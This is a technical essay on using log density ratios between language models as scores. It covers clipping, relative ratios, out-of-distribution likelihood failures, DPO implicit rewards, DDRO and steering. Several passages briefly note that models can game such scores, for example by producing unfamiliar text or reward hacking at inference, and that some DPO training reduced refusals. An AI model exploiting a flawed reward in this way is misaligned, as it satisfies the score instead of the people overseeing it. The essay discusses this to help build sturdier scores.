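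The cutoff is also hard to use on existing text. If 2% of the tokens in good human writing fell below it, a 200-token text would have less than a 2% chance of containing no such tokens, so nearly every text would score minus infinity.

### Other ways to limit the damage

When a third model, the base model, writes the text, as in DExperts, a builder can restrict the choice to tokens that are likely under that model. Multiplying the ratio by the base model's probability is not enough to rule out unlikely tokens. Suppose the base model also gives "NetMessage" a probability of 3×10⁻⁹. At a strength of λ = 2, the ratio of 40,000 becomes a factor of 1.6 billion, and the token's weight before rescaling is 4.8. The base model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary sum to one, so "NetMessage" would probably become the most likely next token. Liu and colleagues therefore discarded the base model's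 unlikely tokens before applying the ratio.

Rules for discarding improbable tokens differ in how many wrong ones they leave. After "unic", keeping the 50 most likely tokens would leave 49 wrong ones, while nucleus sampling would leave only "orn". Both rules exclude anything the base model wouldn't plausibly have written, so if its likely next words are all insults, the ratio can only choose among insults.

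Clipping limits each token's log-ratio to a fixed range, say −3 to +3 nats. It works on existing text, and no single token can dominate a score. But a token like "NetMessage" still gets the full 3 nats, more than most sensible tokens, and ten such tokens add 30 nats. Clipping also discards real evidence when a token's log-ratio is large because the bad source never uses that word.

Abstaining means declining to score text that both models find improbable. For single tokens, a builder could set a probability floor, such as 10⁻⁶, and give a score of zero to any token that falls below it under both models. This removes "NetMessage" from the score. Coverage falls unevenly, because the skipped tokens will often be rare names, technical terms or dialect spellings. In training, a model can also escape a negative score by producing unfamiliar text, so a low reward for such text is safer than zero.

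The table applies these rules to three tokens, including "pharmacist" from the earlier example, which had a probability of 0.30 under the good model and 0.10 under the bad one. The last row uses a bounded ratio.

| Score (nats) | "NetMessage" | "pharmacist" | "orn" after "unic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | 10.6 | 1.10 | 0.0006 |
| Plausibility cutoff, c = 0.1 | excluded | 1.10 | only token left |
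| Clipping at 3 nats | 3 | 1.10 | 0.0006 |
| Abstaining below 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.10 | 0.0006 |
| Log of the relative density ratio, p = ½ | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.0003 |

### The relative density ratio

The plain ratio explodes when its denominator is close to zero. The relative density ratio avoids this by putting some of the good distribution in the denominator:

r_p(y) = G(y) / [p·G(y) + (1 − p)·B(y)], with p between 0 and 1.

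Since B(y) cannot be negative, the denominator of r_p(y) is at least p·G(y), so r_p(y) is at most 1/p. With an even mixture, the limit is 2. By Bayes' rule, p·r_p(y) is the probability that y, if drawn from the mixture, came from the good source. This gives the same limit because no probability exceeds one.

The bound helps most when we estimate the ratio from samples. The average of r_p over texts from the mixture is Σ G(y) = 1, and no value exceeds 1/p, so the average of r_p² is at most 1/p. For an even mixture, this limit is 2 regardless of text length. The corresponding average for the plain ratio was 17,000 in the earlier 200-token example.

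The bound helps much less, however, if we already have two language models. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the bounded ratio by B(y) gives r_p = r / (p·r + 1 − p), where r is the plain ratio. Since r_p always rises with r, both ratios rank texts the same way, and "NetMessage" stays on top. The bound also makes high scores hard to tell apart. With p = ½, plain ratios of 1,000 and 40,000 become 1.998 and 1.99995. A smaller p keeps more of the difference but allows larger values.

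In *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, Xu, Wei and Ma (2025) used the even mixture to study how generated data differ from real data. They trained a neural network to estimate the ratio, with real data in the numerator. The network's output layer keeps every estimate between 0 and 2. It acts like smooth clipping, and its shape affects the results. A value near 2 marks data that the generator rarely produces, and a value near 0 marks data that it produces far too often.

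A simple test used 1,000 samples from each of two normal distributions and moved the means apart. At a distance of 8, the samples hardly overlapped, and a measure of distance based on the relative ratio was almost exactly at its theoretical maximum, as it should be. The same measure based on the plain ratio was still far from its maximum because the network extrapolated badly. The relative ratio also had extrapolation errors, but its bound limited their size.

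Xu and colleagues then tested an image generator on photographs of celebrities. Of 160,000 generated faces, 159,719 had a lower ratio than any real face in the training data. The faces looked realistic, but those with the lowest ratios were mostly frontal portraits with even lighting and plain backgrounds. The network had trained on the same images, so memorisation may explain some of this separation. For gut bacteria data, they scored samples held out from training, and most generated samples also fell outside the region of the real data.

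### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

Rules for single tokens do little about a whole text unlike anything in either model's training data, since each token may be easy to predict from the ones before it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the obvious safeguard, refusing any input with a low likelihood, can fail completely. Likelihood here means probability or, for continuous data, probability density.

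After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, an image model called Glow assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. It averaged 2.39 bits per dimension on the house numbers and 3.46 on the new CIFAR-10 images, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average log-likelihood was about 2,300 nats higher for the house numbers.

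Two other types of model gave the same result, including one that predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reports it in diffusion models too. But a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

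The repetitive text in Li and colleagues' experiment is a close equivalent in language. Its log-probability averaged 2.4 nats per token higher than human text's, although people rarely write so repetitively.

### Typicality and the dispute over it

A model can give house numbers a high likelihood and yet never generate one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, that this happens because the most likely inputs are not typical ones.

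If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails. But there are about 2×10²³ such sequences, so we nearly always see close to 75 heads and practically never see 100. The typical set consists of the sequences whose log-probability is close to the average, and all heads lies outside it.

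This suggests flagging inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those where it is too low. Nalisnick and colleagues compared the average log-likelihood of a batch of inputs with the average for the training data. They set the permitted difference by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

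The test failed when unfamiliar data had about the same likelihoods as the training data. A pixel-by-pixel model trained on clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test caught about 1% of them even in batches of 25.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, rejected the typical-set explanation. They argued that the model is wrong, because we would not expect to find a house number in CIFAR-10 even with unlimited samples, so a perfect model would give house numbers no likelihood. They also called the typical set arbitrary, because replacing one of the 75-heads sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability.

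To show how easily such an error goes unnoticed, they imagined a source that produces a million items equally often. A model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 items that the source never produces. Each of these has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly more than any real item, so the model ranks every impossible item above every possible one. Its average loss on real data rises by only 0.01 nats. If the model gives the same 1-in-a-million probability to just 100 impossible items, the loss rises by 0.0001 nats.

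Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offered another account. If unfamiliar data come from a source Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P̂ is

−D(Q‖P̂) − H(Q),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, the average of −log Q(y), which is high for varied data. Simple data such as house numbers have low entropy, which can more than make up for a poor fit. But Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that the divergence would be infinite for a perfect model if the two kinds of image never overlapped, so bad fit is probably part of the problem.

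There is decent evidence that models misjudge the likelihood of data unlike their training data. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) trained two models on 80,000 samples from a third, whose likelihoods they could estimate closely. One of the two misjudged how the likelihoods of unfamiliar images compared with those of familiar ones. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that models like Glow learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training images.

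Yet Wang and colleagues found that even a normal distribution fitted to the pixels shows the same failure, so it isn't specific to neural networks. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) combines the two views. A model can wrongly give simple images a high density, but over so small a region that it almost never generates one.

I think Zhang and colleagues are right about house numbers, but the typicality test is useful whichever side is right. They themselves say it works because it catches likelihoods that are wrongly high. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) notes that a related score does well on several benchmarks despite the criticism.

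### Why the ratio can be confident and meaningless

Dividing two likelihoods removes the entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the average log-ratio over texts from an unfamiliar source Q is

D(Q‖B̂) − D(Q‖Ĝ),

where Ĝ and B̂ are the fitted good and bad models. This is the difference between two distances, and it says nothing about how large either distance is. Suppose two models trained on English comments score a batch of machine-generated log files. If the files are 1,040 nats from the bad model and 1,000 from the good one, the average score is +40 nats. Read as evidence about the source, that would be odds of more than 10¹⁷ to one in favour of the good source, when the files came from neither.

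Interpreting the likelihood ratio with Bayes' rule assumes that one of the two sources produced the text. If neither did, the ratio mostly reflects how the two models happen to extrapolate.

A ratio can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs if its denominator is a broad model of the background, like Ren and colleagues' model of mutated DNA. A model of toxic comments is too narrow for that job. Even broad denominators sometimes fail. Wang and colleagues compared four tests, all using models that predict one pixel at a time. For the ratio, they used a general image compressor such as PNG as the denominator. Their own test checks whether a model's prediction errors look like random noise, since any leftover pattern suggests data that the model doesn't fit. These are the AUCs:

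| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Low likelihood | Likelihood too low or too high | Ratio | Pattern in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

The ratio is the best of the four in the first three rows and worse than guessing in the last. None of the tests did well with these models when the unfamiliar images differed from CIFAR-10 in subject but not in style; the AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.61.

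### A separate check on familiarity

A score therefore needs a separate check on whether the text resembles either model's training data. The check that takes the least work uses numbers the builder already has. The builder records the average log-probability per token of held-out good-source texts under the good model, and of held-out bad-source texts under the bad model. A new text passes if its average under at least one model falls within that model's usual range, such as the middle 98% of the held-out averages.

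The range needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. If human text averages −3.2 nats per token, a text at −0.8 is suspicious, but a rule that rejected only improbable text would accept it. The range should also be based on texts of similar length to the one being scored, because averages over short texts vary more.

Dauncey and colleagues developed a check that needs more computation. It measures how strongly an input would change the model's parameters if training continued on it. By the end of training, unfamiliar inputs should change the parameters much more than familiar ones. The size of these changes differs between layers by orders of magnitude, so the method models each layer's value separately instead of adding them. It beat the typicality test for most of the models and image sets they tried. For a language model, it would require a backward pass for every text, and the evidence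 so far comes from images.

Kamkari and colleagues accept an image only if the model gives it a high likelihood and also spreads probability in many directions around it. Their check depends on continuous data and has no direct equivalent for tokens.

Builders need to test whichever check they choose on the unfamiliar text it is likely to meet, such as other languages, code, repetition or the odd outputs of a model in training. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any check that scores one input at a time, there is some unfamiliar source on which it does no better than guessing, because that source's texts, though different, produce the same distribution of scores as familiar text.

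## Learning the ratio from labelled examples

A builder who has human judgements of responses can use them to train the ratio instead of picking two existing models. The bad model is a fixed reference model, and the good model starts as a copy of it. Training changes the copy until its log-ratio to the reference is higher for the responses people preferred than for the ones they rejected.

### The DPO loss

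Write π for the model in training, π_ref for the reference model, and s(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) for the log-ratio. Each training example is a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, minimises

−log σ(β [s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}).

This is the Bradley–Terry model of human choice with β·s(y) as the implicit reward. The margin is s(y⁺) − s(y⁻). With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero and 0.13 at a margin of 20 nats.

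If many people compare the same two responses and 73% choose the first, the DPO loss is lowest when β times the margin is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, which means a margin of about 10 nats at β = 0.1. But *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) points out that preference data often have only one comparison per prompt. A larger margin on that pair always lowers its loss, much as a steeper slope always lowers the loss of a classifier whose two samples don't overlap. The size of the margin then depends largely on β, the learning rate and the length of training. So even if a DPO log-ratio ranks responses well, we can't infer a particular strength of preference from a value of 10 nats.

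The log-ratio is also a sum over tokens, so the length of a response affects it. Khorasani and colleagues divided each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, and made two other changes that use how strongly annotators preferred one response. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B trained with all three changes had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. On another set of prompts, it beat DPO while writing shorter responses on average. Because the changes were made together, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

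The loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios, so it also doesn't constrain their individual values. Log-ratios of +5 for the preferred response and −15 for the rejected one give the same loss as −10 and −30. In the second case, training has widened the margin as intended, but the preferred response has become 22,000 times less probable than under the reference model.

The ratio π/π_ref always averages exactly 1 over the reference model's responses. If training pushes the ratios of all the labelled responses far below 1, some other responses must have ratios above 1, and nobody has rated those. The score still ranks the labelled pair correctly, but a search for high-scoring text would find the unrated responses first. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that these responses can even mean the opposite of the preferred one, so that training a model to refuse unsafe prompts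 made it less likely to refuse. The paper traces the problem to pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses are too similar. Removing the worst of these pairs prevented the failure.

### When preferred responses lose probability

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, worked out when this happens. Let a be the gradient of log π(y⁺), the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that log-probability fastest, and let b be the gradient of log π(y⁻). A training step moves the parameters along w⁺a − w⁻b, where the loss determines the two positive weights w⁺ and w⁻. For very small steps, the log-probabilities change at these rates:

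preferred: w⁺|a|² − w⁻(a·b)

rejected: w⁺(a·b) − w⁻|b|²

In practice a·b is usually positive, so lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the preferred one's. In DPO the two weights are always equal. Suppose both weights are 1, with |a| = 1 and |b| = 2, and the cosine ρ of the angle between the gradients is 0.8, so a·b = 1.6. The preferred response's log-probability then changes at a rate of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the rejected one's at 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. The margin grows at a rate of 1.8 while both responses become less probable.

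When ρ is positive, the preferred response avoids losing probability, and the rejected one avoids gaining it, exactly when

ρ|b|/|a| ≤ w⁺/w⁻ ≤ |b|/(ρ|a|).

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. In the example, it runs from 1.6 to 2.5, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too low. The upper end is 1/ρ² times the lower end, a factor of 1.56 when ρ is 0.8 but only 1.02 when ρ is 0.99. This narrowing fits the finding that very similar pairs cause the most trouble.

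Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two weights at each step so that w⁺/w⁻ equals |b|/|a|, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, the preferred response's rate becomes +0.28 and the rejected one's −0.57. The margin grows about half as fast, but the preferred response now becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. To save time, they estimate gradient sizes from the last layer and average them over recent steps. Training Mistral 7B took 11.4 hours with calibration, compared with 11 without it.

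The table shows average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model.

| Model and training method | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, DPO | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SimPO | 45.5 | 45.8 |

DPO's 12-point gain on Mistral comes mostly from fixing a failed run, since several other methods reached about 36 without calibration. Calibration changed little where training already worked. These benchmarks test the models' own answers, so they don't measure whether the calibrated log-ratio ranks other text better.

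### Implicit and explicit reward models

The same preference data can also train an explicit reward model. This model computes a list of numbers h, its internal representation of the prompt and the whole response, and outputs the score u·h, where u is a list of learned weights. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same starting models, with the same data and the same Bradley–Terry loss. The two kinds differed only in how they computed the reward.

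In the simplest experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four preferred responses expressed agreement, and four rejected ones expressed disagreement. The experiment used four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked every pair of these responses correctly, even for new prompts. When the responses were replaced with paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new ones. Guessing would give 0.5, so the implicit models nearly always scored disagreement above agreement.

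To explain this, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a pair changes the score of another response. They held the representations fixed to keep the mathematics manageable. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to h·(h⁺ − h⁻), where h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the other response, the preferred response and the rejected response. Representations mostly capture meaning, so the step also raises the score of a paraphrase of the preferred response.

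For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the response we are scoring and one from a training response. Each pair's term is the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient. For tokens v and w, the coefficient is

κ(v, w) = [1 if v = w, otherwise 0] − π(v | w's context) − π(w | v's context) + Σ π(u | v's context) π(u | w's context),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Terms for the preferred response count positively and terms for the rejected one negatively. The coefficient is positive when the tokens are the same. It is often negative when they differ but each would be a likely choice in the other's place, as synonyms are. So a synonym of a preferred word can lose score because it is a synonym.

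Suppose the possible answers to a prompt are four single tokens, and training prefers "Yes" to "No". With made-up probabilities, and leaving out a constant factor, one step has these effects:

| Answer | Probability | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| No | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Never | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The training step raises the output weights for "Yes" and lowers those for "No". Other tokens only lose some probability when the model rescales the total to one, so "Sure" and "Never" change by the same amount even though they have opposite meanings. Razin and colleagues proved that, with fixed representations and one-token responses, this continues throughout training, so an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 0.5 whatever the representations are. An explicit model eventually ranks correctly any pair that the widest-margin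 separator of the training representations would rank correctly.

The theorem covers a very simple case, and the paraphrase experiment used only eight original responses. Razin and colleagues therefore also ran a more realistic test with six models of one to eight billion parameters. They trained some reward models on UltraFeedback, a large set of chat responses with quality ratings, and others on a set of mathematics problems. These are the shares of pairs that the models ranked correctly:

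| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | New mathematics examples | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The explicit models did better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. The fifth row is the most striking, because the implicit models' accuracy fell from near-perfect to chance when the mathematics came from a different collection. But on unfamiliar subjects the implicit models did as well or better, leading by ten points in the third row. Razin and colleagues did not establish the reason.

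A rival explanation is that an implicit model might fail because it can't learn to write good answers, even if they are easier to recognise than to write. Raising a response's reward in such a model also raises the model's probability of writing it. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally very hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with an accuracy of 0.993 on new networks, slightly above the explicit model's 0.980, yet it never generated a correct route.

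A theorem shows that an implicit model can score every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one while multiplying the total probability of correct answers by no more than e^{δ/β}. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model might still do so only once in 45 million.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), an earlier comparison by Lin, Seto and colleagues, also found that implicit models generalise worse, though by less. They trained both kinds on chat and summarisation data, using Gemma and Mistral models. On new examples from the training data set, neither kind had an advantage. On other data sets, the explicit model won more than 90% of the comparisons. Across five kinds of shift, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average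 and 7% lower at worst. Most of the test sets were still chat or summaries, so this doesn't contradict the result for mathematics and code. This comparison was also less tightly controlled than the later one, because the two kinds of model had different learning rates and numbers of training passes.

Lin and colleagues also tested how the choice of reward model affects further training. Starting from the same DPO-trained Gemma 2B, they repeatedly generated new responses, labelled them with one of the reward models and trained on the labels. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit rewards but only to 11.1% with implicit ones.

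### Fitting the density ratio itself

DPO fits only the difference between two log-ratios. An alternative is to fit the log-ratio of each response. Let G be the distribution of preferred responses and B that of rejected ones. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) propose several such losses in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*. One is log(1 + e^{−s(y)}) for a preferred response and log(1 + e^{s(y)}) for a rejected one.

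This is the logistic classifier's loss with the log-ratio s(y) as the logit. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, the ideal log-ratio is therefore s(y) = log [G(y)/B(y)]. The model can reach this value for every response only if π_ref × G/B sums to one over all responses. This always holds if B is the reference distribution, but generally not otherwise. Unlike DPO's loss, this loss rises on the preferred response when both responses lose probability. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it generally kept the preferred response's probability from falling.

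*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) starts from a different objection to DPO, that people's choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 70% of people prefer response 1 to response 2, 70% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. Bradley–Terry would need all three reward differences to be positive, but they add up to zero, so the model can't fit these choices however much data we collect.

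Higuchi and Suzuki want a statistically consistent method, meaning that with more data the trained model gets ever closer to the right answer. They define the right answer as G, the distribution of responses that annotators approve, so if annotators approve padded answers, a consistent method will train the model to pad.

Their method, DDRO for short, uses single responses that annotators have approved or rejected, so it needs no comparisons. They assume that the responses come from the reference model and that annotators approve the same share p of them for every prompt. The reference distribution is then a mixture:

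π_ref = p·G + (1 − p)·B.

If training succeeds and π equals G, the mixture also determines B. Substituting π for G gives the model's estimate of the ratio B/G,

g(y) = [π_ref(y)/π(y) − p] / (1 − p).

The loss is the average of log(1 + g) over approved responses plus the average of log(1 + 1/g) over rejected ones. This is again the logistic classifier's loss, but the classifier is built from the language model, so fitting the ratio also trains the model to write like G.

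The trouble is that g can reach zero or grow without limit. With p = ½, it falls to zero when π(y) reaches twice π_ref(y). Beyond that point, the estimate of B is negative and the loss for a rejected response is undefined. As π(y) approaches that point, the weight on the rejected response's gradient grows without limit. The weight is 1 when π equals π_ref, 3 when π is 1.5 times π_ref, and 199 when π is 1.99 times π_ref. A 200-token response doubles in probability if each token's probability rises by 0.35%, so training can easily reach that point. g goes to infinity as the probability π gives a response approaches zero.

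Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient, so they passed each example's loss through a function that flattens large values. They tested models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. DDRO matched or beat two other methods for singly labelled responses on four of five benchmarks. It also did about as well as DPO, or slightly better, on data from which they had removed the pairing.

When Chen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DDRO, the model averaged 16.5 on the six benchmarks and scored zero on both mathematics tests. Their formulas for DDRO's gradient match the loss without the flattening, so it was probably the original loss that failed. Reward calibration raised the average to 36.3. On Qwen 2.5 7B, DDRO worked well without calibration.

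### The relative-ratio version

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that the flattening also changes which model minimises the loss, so the proof of consistency no longer covers the method people actually run. They keep the mixture assumption but fit G/π_ref instead of B/G. Under that assumption, G/π_ref is the relative density ratio, which cannot exceed 1/p, and the model's estimate of it is simply π/π_ref, or e^{s(y)}. The loss is

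(1 + p) log(1 + e^{s(y)}) − s(y) for an approved response, and

(1 − p) log(1 + e^{s(y)}) for a rejected one.

The weight on a rejected response's gradient is (1 − p)σ(s(y)), which is never more than 1 − p. With p = ½ and π at 1.99 times π_ref, the weight is 0.33, compared with 199 for DDRO. The loss raises an approved response's probability until π reaches π_ref/p, and lowers it above that point. As with any relative density ratio, this limit makes high scores hard to tell apart.

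Takahashi and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in π shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, if the model can represent G. Higuchi and Suzuki had proved the same rate, but their bound divides by the square of the smallest nonzero probability that G gives any response, and the new bound does not. For a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.2, that probability is about 10⁻¹⁴⁰, which makes the earlier bound useless.

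Even so, an error in the probability of a whole response is a poor measure of success. If two models assign probabilities of 10⁻¹⁴⁰ and 10⁻¹⁵⁰ to the same response, the squared error is almost zero, but the ratio is wrong by a factor of ten billion. An intermediate step of the proof is more useful for scoring because it bounds the average squared error of the ratio. With the logistic loss, this bound requires the fitted ratio to stay below some fixed limit.

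The experiments compare the new method with DDRO and with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), an older method that also uses singly labelled responses. In the first data set, each prompt has either an approved or a rejected response. In the second, each prompt has both, so DPO could also train on it. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent:

| Data | Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
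|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt | KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| One response per prompt | DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| One response per prompt | Relative ratio | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| Both responses | KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Both responses | DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Both responses | Relative ratio | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Both responses, as pairs | DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

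The relative ratio has a modest advantage on the first data set, statistically significant for the two Llama models, but no advantage over DDRO on the second. Takahashi and colleagues say it is competitive with DPO on larger models. But DPO clearly beats it on Qwen 3B and loses to it on Llama 3B, so the model family seems to matter more than size.

Training was also steadier with the relative-ratio method. DDRO moved the log-ratios of both approved and rejected responses far from zero, while the relative-ratio method changed them less and still widened the gap between the two groups.

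The mixture assumption was false in these experiments, because the responses came from other models and the approval rate probably varied between prompts. The results changed little when Takahashi and colleagues varied p, which is reassuring. The false assumption may also matter less for scoring than for writing, since the loss still pulls s(y) towards the log of the relative density ratio between the labelled sets. But the score is still a sum of token log-ratios, so a better loss is unlikely to remove the sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found.

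### Which kind of score to build

For ranking finished responses on a familiar subject, a builder with enough preference labels should normally train an explicit reward model. The controlled comparisons favour explicit models, as do results for published models. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8B Llama model trained with DPO averaged 55.4, while the explicit reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, built on an 8B Qwen model, averaged 70.0. The two models also differ in their training data, so the size of the gap is only weak evidence about the type of reward.

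If the labels cover chat and the score is for mathematics or code, the choice is less clear. Implicit models led by ten points there, but the lead comes from one set of experiments and has not been explained. It would therefore be sensible to train both kinds and compare them on a few hundred labelled examples from the new subject.

A learned ratio is more attractive when the builder needs a score for each token, as in steering, because it provides one even if people have labelled only whole responses. However, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a mismatch in a common way of doing this. Training fits the sum of the token scores over the whole response to a correctness label, but the builder then scores unfinished responses with partial sums, which training never fitted. Two sets of token scores can have the same total but place the error at completely different steps.

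The choice of loss depends largely on the form of the labels. DPO suits pairs, preferably ones in which the two responses clearly differ. The log-probability of preferred responses is worth tracking during training, and if it keeps falling, reward calibration is easy to try. The relative-ratio loss suits separate approvals and rejections, such as users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Losses that fit each response separately are also better when the level of the score matters, for instance when a filter uses a fixed cutoff.

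A ratio of existing models makes most sense when there are few or no preference labels. Xu and colleagues' score for ranking responses needed none, although a trained explicit reward model produced better results when they controlled for length. If there is a small collection of good and bad texts but no comparisons, a reasonable compromise is to fine-tune one model on the good texts and another on the bad, as in DExperts. Each model learns to predict all of its own texts, so training doesn't lower the probability of good text to widen the margin between good and bad.

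## Steering and ranking with the score

A builder can use the log-ratio to shift what a model writes or to choose among responses it has written. Both uses favour high-scoring text, including text that scores high by mistake.

### The steering formula

Steering multiplies the probability P that a base model gives a response by a power of the ratio:

P_steered(y) = P(y) × [G(y) / B(y)]^λ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the base model gives two responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their ratios are 0.5 and 2. At a strength of λ = 1 the products are 0.3 and 0.8, which rescale to 0.27 and 0.73. At λ = 2 they are 0.15 and 1.6, which rescale to 0.09 and 0.91.

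At λ = 1, the formula is exact Bayesian conditioning when the denominator is the base model and the numerator is the distribution of the base model's good responses. The ratio is then P(good | y)/P(good), and multiplying it by the base model's probability P(y) gives P(y | good).

With a separate bad model in the denominator, the ratio is proportional to the odds that a response is good, and odds have no upper limit. Suppose two responses have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99 of being good. Conditioning favours the second by a factor of 1.1. Their odds are 9 and 99, so steering at λ = 1 favours the second by a factor of 11. The two methods nearly agree only when good responses are rare.

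Raising λ counts the same evidence several times, as if each count were independent. It also multiplies everything in the log-ratio, including nuisances and errors, which is why GeDi's dialect penalty grew with the steering strength. An error of 3 nats multiplies a response's probability by 20 at λ = 1 and by 403 at λ = 2.

### One token at a time

The formula describes whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing the exact probability of the next token requires a sum over every possible continuation. Steering systems therefore usually apply the formula to each next token and rescale at every step, which gives a different distribution from the one the formula defines.

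Suppose a response has two steps, the base model is also the bad model, and λ = 2. The first word is "Ask" or "Wait", and both models give each a probability of 0.5. After "Wait", both models assign the same probabilities to the next step. After "Ask", the good model gives "a pharmacist" 0.9 and "a friend" 0.1, while the bad model gives each 0.5.

| Response | Base | Ratio squared | Token by token | Whole response |
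|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a pharmacist | 0.25 | 3.24 | 0.494 | 0.614 |
| Ask a friend | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Wait an hour | 0.25 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.189 |
| Wait a day | 0.25 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.189 |

Token-by-token steering leaves the probability of "Ask" at 0.5 because its own ratio is 1. The whole-response formula raises it to 0.62 because "Ask" can lead to the response with the highest ratio. Token-by-token steering omits the average of the squared ratio over possible continuations, which is 1.64 after "Ask" and 1 after "Wait". The two methods agree at λ = 1 if the base model is the bad model, because both then reproduce the good model.

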